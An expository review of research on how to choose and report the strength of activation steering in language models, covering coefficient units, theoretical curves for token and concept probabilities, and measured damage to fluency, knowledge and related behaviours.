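# Choosing the strength of activation steering relative to a model's natural activations

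## What a steering coefficient measures

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and steering edits them partway through the computation. Usually, the edit adds a fixed vector that represents a concept or behaviour, such as a cheerful tone, a habit of refusing requests, or the topic of weddings.

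Every such edit has a direction and a size. Research has mostly focused on finding good directions, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that size is much less well understood. If the edit is too small, the behaviour does not appear. If it is too large, the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical. The usable range is the set of sizes at which the behaviour appears and the writing is still acceptable, and overshooting means going above that range.

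Papers usually report steering strength as the coefficient α that multiplies the steering vector. This coefficient is hard to interpret on its own because the vector's length and the activations it is added to differ between experiments. An α of 6 may barely change the output in one experiment and ruin it in another.

### The residual stream and normalisation

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer of the network then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

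Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at a middle layer stays in the sum through to the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final stream as h + αv + R(α), where h is the stream at the steered layer, αv is the edit, and R(α) is everything the later layers add, including any changes the edit causes in their outputs.

Before each attention or feed-forward computation in those later layers, a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream vector. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so a vector and a copy ten times longer produce the same output. The effect of an edit on a layer's input therefore depends on the edit's size relative to the vector it is added to. An edit of length 6 is a much bigger intervention on a vector of length 20 than on one of length 200.

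### Where steering vectors come from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient", typically below 15, and added it at a few token positions. They chose the coefficient and the layer by grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20.

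One pair of prompts carries accidents of wording, so later work tends to average over many. A difference of means is the average activation on examples that show the concept minus the average on examples that do not:

v = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept)

Averaging removes random differences between examples but not systematic ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately skewed their examples so that about 90% came from one cluster of topics. A vector built from averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Most of that vector's length lay along the topic direction, so most of the size of any edit made with it was a change in topic.

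A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labelled examples. It is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with a value on each token for how active it is. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compute that value by taking the dot product of the activation with an "encoder" direction, adding a constant and setting low results to zero. To steer, they add a "decoder" direction, which need not match the encoder direction. Adding α times the decoder direction raises the feature's value, before the cut-off, by α times the dot product of the two directions, which can be more or less than α. Clamping instead sets the feature to a chosen value, regardless of its previous value.

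### Why α alone says little

The additive edit fits on one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token. A negative α pushes h away from the concept. The edit's length, called its displacement, is |α| · ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of v.

Papers treat the vector's length, ‖v‖, differently. Wu and colleagues rescale most of their vectors to length 1, which makes displacement equal to |α|. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly keep the raw difference of means. Their main plots of next-token probabilities run to α = 200, and their plots for the same experiment with normalised vectors run to α = 2,000. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, m, because raw lengths varied across the seven behaviours it studied, and tests coefficients from −2 to 2. Comparing a coefficient of 2 from Raj with 15 from Turner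 and colleagues or 200 from Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore requires knowing the lengths of the vectors.

Giving steering vectors equal lengths solves only part of the problem, because the size of the activations they are added to also varies. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the activation norm, the Euclidean length of the activation vector, grows with model size. The norm also changes with depth. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model towards fear, the average norm ranges from about 244 to about 391 across three neighbouring layers. A displacement of 40 is 16% of the lower norm and 10% of the higher one.

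Within one layer, the norm varies less, at least in some models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured it at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. Past the first three layers, the standard deviation of the norm was at most 8.5% of its average in the four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight tested. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also found that the norm varied fairly little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more in Gemma. Both papers measured only the last token of a text, so their results don't show how much the norm varies from token to token within a prompt, which is the variation that matters when an edit covers every token.

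Steering experiments also differ in which tokens receive the edit. Turner and colleagues steered a few positions in the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added the same vector at every position of the prompt, and in a further experiment only at the last. Raj steered every token from the start of the model's answer. An edit at one position has the same coefficient and displacement as the same edit repeated over several hundred, but there is little reason to expect the same result. No unit of size includes the positions edited, so a report of steering strength has to state them separately.

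### One edit in every unit

Relative strength is displacement divided by the activation norm. Raj computes it as η = |α| · m / r, where |α| · m is the displacement and r is the average norm at that layer on unsteered text. Xenos and colleagues instead scale each edit to the activation norm of the token that receives it.

Projection is a measure of position along the steering direction. For an activation h it is

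p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

and the edit moves it from p to p + α‖v‖. Every token shifts by the same amount, wherever it started. The natural range is the set of values that the projection takes on ordinary text when nobody intervenes.

As an invented example, suppose the activation norm is 20 and v has length 1. The projection averages 1 on ordinary text without the concept and 4 on text with it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases. The highest observed projection is 9, and α is 6.

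| Yardstick | Its size | The edit in that unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 20 | 30% of the norm |
| Gap between the two averages | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 mean gaps |
| Standard deviation of projections | 1.5 | 4 standard deviations |
| Highest observed projection | 9 | two thirds of the maximum |

All four descriptions are correct, but the same shift sounds moderate as thirty percent of the norm and extreme as four standard deviations. They also omit the token's starting value. A token at 1 moves to 7, which is high but within the natural range, while a token at 4, where the concept is already present, moves to 10, beyond anything in the reference text.

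If v points along the difference of means, the mean gap (the distance between the two average projections) is exactly the length of the raw, unscaled vector. In the example, the raw vector would have length 3, so α = 2 would produce the same edit as α = 6 with the unit vector. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the raw vectors are 33 to 59 long and the stream's norms are 244 to 391, so one activation norm equals roughly seven mean gaps. The study uses the mean gap as its unit, on the grounds that an edit as long as the activation itself would exceed any contrast in the data and produce degenerate text.

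Relative strength is also easy to misread as growth in the activation's length. The new length follows from

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h · v) + α²‖v‖²

For the token at 1, this gives a squared length of 400 + 12 + 36 = 448, so the length is about 21.2. For the token at 4, the squared length is 484 and the length is exactly 22. Most of the 30% edit is perpendicular to the original activation, so it increases the lengths by only 6% and 10% and mainly changes the activations' direction.

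The natural range is also an incomplete guide, because it covers only one direction out of thousands. A projection of 7 occurs in ordinary text, but presumably in passages full of the concept, where the activation also differs in many other ways. If steering moves the projection to 7 on a token from an unrelated passage and leaves all other directions unchanged, the resulting activation may still be off-distribution, meaning unlike any the model produces by itself.

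A common unit allows a fair comparison between two steering edits, but it does not predict their effects, which can differ even when the edits are the same size. Raj compared 109 steering edits with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. The steering vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.124, compared with 0.001 for the random vectors. Raj also held relative strength at 0.20 and steered one behaviour while measuring the others. The average side effect was about 0.036 when steering 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested.

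### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers usually justify adding vectors by the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and count 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025.

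The strong version of the claim is that models represent all their features this way, and the weak version is that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues prefer to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

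They also distinguish whether a linear formula can read a concept off the activations from whether the model uses that representation to produce its output, two questions the literature often confuses. Steering depends on the second. Wu and colleagues found that directions from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected concepts very well but steered poorly. Given one text with the concept and one without, the directions ranked the right one higher about 94% of the time. As steering vectors, they scored 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the experimenters had picked the best strength for each concept.

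Even if a model does use a direction, the linear representation hypothesis does not imply that doubling the coefficient doubles the behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes a linear representation as one in which features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Both properties concern activations, but the text also depends on the remaining layers, which are not linear, and on the softmax, which cannot push a probability above 1.

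Because of the softmax, an answer's probability does not rise in proportion to α even when its score does. For example, if a model is choosing between two answers and each extra unit of α adds exactly 2 to the steered answer's score relative to the other, starting from −4, the steered answer's probability rises from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, 88% and 98%. The four steps are the same size in activation space, but the middle two each raise the probability by 38 percentage points and the outer two by only 10 each.

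Turner and colleagues took the success of activation addition as experimental evidence that models represent features linearly and use them. Their results support a causal role for the directions they tested, but they don't establish that the response is proportional or that a direction keeps its meaning at any distance. A model learns from activations inside the natural range. Even if a direction represented a concept faithfully from 1 to 9 in the invented example, the linear hypothesis wouldn't tell us how the later layers handle a value of 10, let alone 40.

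## How output changes as the coefficient grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues first analysed a much simpler next-word predictor that leaves out the later layers of a transformer, which are too complicated to solve on paper. A short formula gives the effect of any coefficient in this predictor. The researchers then checked whether real language models behave similarly.

### The simplified model

The predictor, an "unconstrained features model", stores one vector h for each context (the text so far). It multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then applies the softmax. The model has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation, and training can set each context's vector to any value.

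The training data is artificial too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into concepts, which are non-overlapping groups of equal size. In their example, the three concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. Each token z has probability a_z after a context from its own concept and a smaller probability b_z after any other context. For instance, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

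They also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data. This is nearly achievable for data this simple, and a model they trained reached a loss of 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317. Their treatment of concepts is much less realistic, because real passages mix several concepts and an abstract one such as lying has no fixed list of words, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge.

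The steering vector v is a difference of means, and because the scores are a linear function of h, adding αv raises the score of token z by α times a fixed amount, which they call the token's log-odds:

M(z) = mean of log p(z) over contexts with the concept − mean of log p(z) over contexts without it

For a token in the target concept, M(z) equals log(a_z / b_z), which is always positive. For every other token it is zero or negative. M measures how distinctive a token is of the concept, so a rare word can have a higher M than a common one. After steering, the token's probability is

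p(z, α) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where p(z) is its probability without steering and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from. Without steering, "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.02, "happy" 0.18 and "the" 0.80. Steering towards joy raises their scores by 3, 2 and 0 for each unit of α. These numbers are invented, but the formula then fixes everything else:

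| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | Both joy words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.355 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.525 | 0.316 | 0.684 | 0.51 |
| 1.46 | 0.278 | 0.582 | 0.140 | 0.860 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.308 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.141 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 6.56 |

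"Happy" belongs to the target concept, and its score rises each time the coefficient increases. But its probability peaks near 0.58 and then falls to 0.14, because the score for "ecstatic" rises faster.

The general rule comes from differentiating the formula. A token's probability changes at the rate

dp/dα = p(z, α) · (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore gains while its M is above the average and loses once the average has overtaken it. The average always increases with α, because steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with higher M. In the example it starts at 0.42 and reaches 2, the value for "happy", when "ecstatic" is exactly twice as likely as "the". That happens at α = ln(80)/3, or about 1.46.

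Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token follows this pattern, rising to a single peak and then falling as α increases. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout. Tokens in the target concept always peak at a larger α than the rest, because the average reaches their M later. Many of the other tokens peak at a negative α, so any positive steering makes them less likely.

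The position of a peak also depends on the prompt. Suppose a different prompt made both joy words ten times less likely, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.018, while the steering vector and the three values of M stayed the same. The peak for "happy" would then move from α ≈ 1.46 to α ≈ 2.30, and its peak probability would be lower, at about 0.38.

The table also shows one way overshooting can begin. Between α = 3 and α = 4, the total probability of the joy words rises by only 0.003, because it is already close to 1, while "ecstatic" goes from 69% to 86%. Once a concept's words have almost all the probability, more strength mostly narrows the choice among them, and a model that picks the same word 86% of the time will soon repeat itself.

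### The probability of the concept

The total probability of all the tokens in the target concept follows a smoother curve. In the example, it keeps rising from 0.20 towards 1 even while the probability of "happy" falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this total always increases with α and describe its shape as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steepens and levels off.

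The proof uses the concept's log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. The log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If this rate were constant, the curve would be an exact sigmoid. In the example, the rate starts at 2.1 and approaches 3 as "ecstatic" replaces "happy", so the S-shaped curve is slightly lopsided. The rate cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary.

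Concepts other than the target can behave in two ways. If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as α increases. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability goes to zero at both extremes. (The text of the paper describes this second case as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula and its proof give zero, and the slides of a 2026 talk on the work by Taimeskhanov and colleagues show a curve that rises and then falls.)

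Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also derive a sigmoid, but from a Bayesian model. They treat the language model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and updating it by Bayes' rule. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, and steering changes the prior odds. The two effects add in log odds, and the steering term is proportional to the coefficient. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by asking yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the curve at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

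A prompt that already contains many examples can therefore be near the steep part of the curve, where a small change in the coefficient flips the behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that the log-odds change linearly with the coefficient only at small strengths. For larger strengths, the paper adds a term for the loss of effect as activations move away from those the model normally produces, and with that term the response can collapse.

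### The cost to ordinary text

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so it rises when the model gives those tokens less probability. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that steering raises it by

ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's unsteered predictions, averaged across contexts. In the three-token example the variance is 0.72, which gives a rise of about 0.36α². The last column of the table has the exact values, on the assumption that the text follows the unsteered probabilities. At α = 1 the true rise is 0.51, so the approximation is already well short.

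The rise in cross-entropy has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero and a small step barely raises the loss. The benefit of steering, however, grows roughly in proportion to α when α is small. In the example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in the joy words' total probability, from 0.036 to 0.076, but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy, from 0.004 to 0.016.

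Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. That follows for a perfect model measured on its training text. But a real model does not exactly minimize the loss on whatever text someone tests it on, so a little steering could presumably improve its predictions on text full of the target concept.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues derived a similar trade-off in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), before Taimeskhanov and colleagues published what their ICML summary calls the first mathematical analysis of steering strength. Wolf and colleagues assumed that steering cleanly separates desired from undesired answers at the last layer and acts as random noise on unrelated questions. Under those assumptions, the target behaviour stays above an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows, and the probability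 of answering an unrelated question correctly stays below a curve that falls with the square of the coefficient near zero. Both results are bounds, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues give exact curves for a more artificial model.

### Very large coefficients in a real transformer

In the simplified model, scores grow without limit as α increases, so all the probability ends up on the token with the highest M. Cross-entropy also keeps rising, at a rate that approaches 2.58 per unit of α in the example. A transformer behaves differently because of its normalisation layers.

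In the final residual stream, h + αv + R(α), the later layers contribute only R(α). Because they normalise their inputs, each of their computations receives a vector of limited size and returns one of limited size, however large α becomes. The number of layers is finite, so R(α) stays below some fixed bound while αv keeps growing. Before it computes scores, the model normalises the stream once more. Leaving aside a constant factor and the learned weights, as α goes to infinity

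(h + αv + R(α)) / ‖h + αv + R(α)‖ → v / ‖v‖

The scores therefore approach those the model would compute from v alone, which do not depend on the prompt. For very negative α, they approach the scores for −v.

For example, suppose that h + R(α) has a length of 100 and is perpendicular to v. The cosine similarity between the whole stream and v is 0.71 when αv also has a length of 100, and 0.995 when αv has a length of 1,000. At the larger length, the prompt has almost no influence on the next token.

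This limit explains why badly overshot text has no grammar. If the edit also covers each new token as the model generates it, the model draws every token from nearly the same distribution, whatever came before. Cross-entropy levels off because the model now makes one fixed prediction for all text. The most likely tokens are those v scores highest, which may include punctuation or word fragments rather than words that express the concept. The S-shaped guarantee from Wolf and colleagues can't hold at unlimited strength in such a model, because it relies on the change at the last layer growing with the coefficient, and normalisation stops that growth.

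### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen3 8B. The rest were versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards 12 concepts, including character traits such as evil, joy and sycophancy and topics such as maths and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. They compared these texts with either 500 samples that the tested model produced from an empty prompt or 500 texts by Gemma on the opposite concept.

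As α grew, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. The plotted tokens were some of the eight most likely at α = 200. The top tokens were usually related to the concept: "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths. They were less related to the concept when early layers were steered.

These plots can't show how much of the vocabulary follows the predicted pattern, because a token that peaked at α = 20 and then vanished would not be among the most likely tokens at α = 200. The reason for the pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered intermediate layers, the tokens that became dominant were generally not the ones with the most extreme M. The dominant tokens had the most extreme M only when they steered the final layer, where a transformer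 most resembles the simplified model.

The tests for whole concepts used 12 prompts with 32 completions each at every strength, giving 384 texts per point on the curve. Gemma 3 12B then judged whether each text expressed the concept. It was instructed to count any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. Complete gibberish can therefore produce a concept probability near 1 in these tests, so the top of the sigmoid does not mark a usable range.

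The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, but in the appendix Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic when steering at early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models. For certain layers and concepts, a hyphen or a full stop was the most likely next token over a range of coefficients, so the output degenerated and the concept's measured probability dropped.

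Another failure came from the judge when Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil. As the coefficient grew, the concept probability rose, dipped, and then rose again. The texts from the first rise contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of what should not count, removed most of this false rise. Several instruction-tuned models gave similar curves when used as the judge, but a small base model gave unreliable ones.

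The cross-entropy results were the most regular. On a million tokens of web text, every model showed the predicted U shape around α = 0 and a plateau at large positive and negative values. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as the models were steered further towards evil.

### Earlier measurements

Both shapes were known before anyone derived them from a model of training. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B towards qualities such as humour, creativity and truthfulness. They tried 31 strengths, ranging from −128 to 128 for Llama 2 and from −512 to 512 for Mistral, and edited between 8 and 32 layers at once. After each addition they rescaled the activation to its original length, so the coefficient changed only the activation's direction.

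Von Rütte and colleagues found that the effect on a concept was roughly proportional to α until the concept was always present or always absent, and they modelled it with tanh, a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. They also found that the logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy, rose with α². Taimeskhanov and colleagues later derived the same quadratic law, but their theorem supports it only near α = 0. Von Rütte and colleagues fitted the quadratic only to points where perplexity was below 2,000 (a cross-entropy of about 7.6). This excluded the most badly damaged outputs, and the fit did not show that the curve eventually flattens.

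Von Rütte and colleagues also found that the scale of the curves can vary widely. For each model and concept, they recorded the largest strength that kept perplexity below 10 under the best settings they had found. In the chat version of Llama 2, this limit was 4 for creativity and 12 for truthfulness. In the base version of Mistral, it was 32 for truthfulness and 256 for humour. Some of this spread comes from differences in the type of vector and the number of layers edited. The size of the effect also varied. At the limits for each concept, steering moved the share of humorous responses between 26% and 84% in the Llama 2 chat model, but moved the share of creative responses only between 30% and 43% in base Mistral.

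### Why the theory gives no coefficient

None of these formulas gives a value of α for steering a particular model. A token's peak depends on M, which the simplified model treats as a fixed number for each token. In a transformer steered at a middle layer, the later layers respond to the edit, so a token's score does not rise by the same amount for every unit of α. A user could measure the quadratic law's coefficient at small strengths, but the theorem does not give the range of α over which the law remains accurate.

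Wolf and colleagues used activations to estimate the steepness constant of their S-shaped lower bound. Changes at the last layer of Llama 2 13B gave a value of 0.1 to 0.4, whereas fitting the curve to the model's measured behaviour gave 0.5 to 3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a lower bound can be well below the measured values, but anyone who had set the coefficient from the first estimate would probably have used one several times too large. Bigelow and colleagues made much more accurate predictions, but only after measuring the same model on the same task at other strengths.

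The slides by Taimeskhanov and colleagues list an "actionable choice of α" as future work, but the published paper proposes a two-step procedure that uses the theory to narrow the range of coefficients and then measurements to choose among them.

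## Measured gains and damage at different strengths

Any measurement of steering strength has to track how far the target behaviour moves and what else changes as the coefficient grows. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to do both in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. It picked 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, out of millions, and added each one to the residual stream at "steering factors" from −20 to 20, a range it describes as arbitrary.

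Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, changed little at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped steeply outside that range. On MMLU, the range was the same for all 29 features. Its edges are approximate because the researchers tested only nine factors between −20 and 20 and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question.

The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives examples of steered text. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they steered a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model produced six endings, using both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it produced one ending, with "she", and added that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it did not complete the sentence and instead produced text about women in elementary-school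 teaching.

Steering between −5 and 5 had large effects on the opinions the model chose. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views over that range increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. But even in this range, which protected test scores, the effects were not specific to the targeted topic. The gender-bias feature raised age-bias scores by 13% and gender-bias scores by only 10%. The anti-abortion feature changed anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

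Some of this spillover would probably occur with any method. When a prompt made the model generally support abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when a prompt made it generally oppose abortion. The two opinions presumably go together in the training text, so moving one tends to move the other. Spillover can also be welcome. Two features for neutrality and balanced views tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested.

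### Four kinds of damage

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. A steered model should keep its general abilities, keep the behaviours closely related to the target, and keep those related behaviours even under adversarial prompts. Of the twelve earlier studies they list, eight checked general abilities, two checked related behaviours and none checked adversarial prompts. General abilities include both fluent writing and correct answers, which can fail separately, so there are four kinds of damage to look for:

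| Damage | What it looks like | Tests that show it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate text | Repeated words, broken grammar, answers that drift off the question | Ratings of coherence and relevance, counts of repeated word pairs | Multiple-choice accuracy, counts of words linked to the target |
| Lost knowledge or reasoning | Wrong answers or invented facts, often in fluent text | Questions with known answers, comparison with a source text | Perplexity, repetition counts, fluency ratings |
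| Changes in related behaviour | Higher age bias after steering on gender | A separate test for each behaviour | Tests of fluency and general knowledge |
| Weaker robustness | Safe replies to plain harmful requests but not to disguised ones | Adversarial prompts, prompts unlike those used for tuning | Any test on ordinary prompts |

### Degenerate text and invented facts

Summarising is a demanding test of steering because the model has to write fluently and stay faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They targeted topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two sides of 100 text pairs, without rescaling, so a strength of 1 added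 exactly that difference. They tested eleven strengths from −5 to 5.

Moderate strengths produced clear gains. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries (on a scale from −1 to 1) rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. A prompt encouraging a positive tone gave an average of 0.27.

At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model. Braun and colleagues describe two stages. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events the article never mentioned, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering vector. They invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, which is more a matter of style than content. Larger models tolerated more steering. Braun and colleagues tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so it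 is unclear where in that range the second stage usually begins.

The limits on strength also depended on the attribute being steered. In Llama 8B, the summaries' similarity to reference summaries stayed steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 for sentiment, but for toxicity it dropped substantially at strengths above 1. Toxic content hardly appeared below a strength of 2, and at that strength the text often collapsed into loops of toxic words. Steering alone therefore had almost no usable range for toxicity, probably because safety training works against it. Adding a prompt lowered the strength required. In Gemma 12B, shifting average sentiment by 0.5 took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but a strength of only 0.5 with a matching prompt.

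The target score doesn't show whether the text is still readable, because broken text can raise or lower it. Repeated toxic words score highly on a toxicity classifier, so the toxicity score rose as the summaries degraded. The topic score rose up to a strength of 2, then fell at 5 as the text degraded.

Among the automatic measures of text quality, the share of distinct word pairs was the most sensitive at moderate strengths. Perplexity is less reliable for detecting repetition because each repeat in a loop is easy to predict, but it can still be informative. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on steering Qwen3.6-27B, cross-entropy rose with the coefficient under uniform steering, consistent with a judge's ratings of lost coherence.

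None of these measures is good at catching invented facts. A made-up happy ending can be as varied and as easy to predict as a true one. Comparing a summary with a reference helps, but the summary can share most of its words with the reference and still contain a false claim. Braun and colleagues identified the invention stage by reading examples and acknowledge that their automatic measures can't fully capture subtle cases.

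### How the best coefficient varies by behaviour

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, writing styles, personas such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and undesirable behaviours such as deception. Bas and Novak steered layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

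In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait scores rose until the coefficient reached a low to moderate value and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Most of the S-shaped curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured did not decline, probably in part because their judge accepted nonsense that contained the right words, whereas Bas and Novak scored how strongly each response displayed the trait.

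The position of the peak depended on the type of behaviour. Personality traits and undesirable behaviours declined early, public figures lost quality early and did worst overall, and a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting styles, benefited from stronger steering. It is less clear which types respond best. Bas and Novak report that personas and styles reached the highest trait scores in the coefficient sweep, but in their later comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas only 67.1.

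Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. These averages can mix sensible coefficients with excessive ones, so they don't describe steering at its best setting.

Bas and Novak also tested whether vectors built from more widely separated examples worked better. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that separation can't be used to choose a coefficient in advance. That may be true, but their test doesn't show it, because they correlated separation with the average score, not with the coefficient at which each behaviour peaked.

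The amount of data did matter. For the vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors made from more examples kept improving at higher ones. This is probably because an average over few examples contains more random error, which a larger coefficient multiplies along with the concept.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how far they could steer each of 67 behaviours before the text degraded. They accepted a coefficient only if the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text rose by no more than 20% and the text was not too repetitive. In Gemma 3 4B, the largest acceptable coefficient varied more than sevenfold across behaviours, from 0.008 to 0.06. Anthropic's single range for all 29 features may therefore be unusual, or may reflect the coarse spacing of its tests.

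### Lost knowledge and reasoning

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge over a wide range of steering strengths. Its method builds a steering vector from SAE features. It compares average feature values on texts with and without the target, discards features that are active on many kinds of text, keeps a few of the largest differences, and computes a vector predicted to produce those differences. The paper compared this vector with a difference of means and two other SAE-based vectors. All four vectors had length 1, so the coefficient equals the size of the displacement.

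When Gemma 2 2B was steered at layer 12, perplexity on web text began to climb at a displacement of about 40 for all four types of vector. Scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro stayed close to normal at displacements below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. The similar turning points suggest that, at this layer of this model, displacement affected general abilities more than the way the vector was made.

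A score near zero also indicates the kind of damage. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that picked letters at random would get about 25% right. The steered model had presumably stopped giving valid answers and was producing degenerate text, so the test no longer measured its knowledge.

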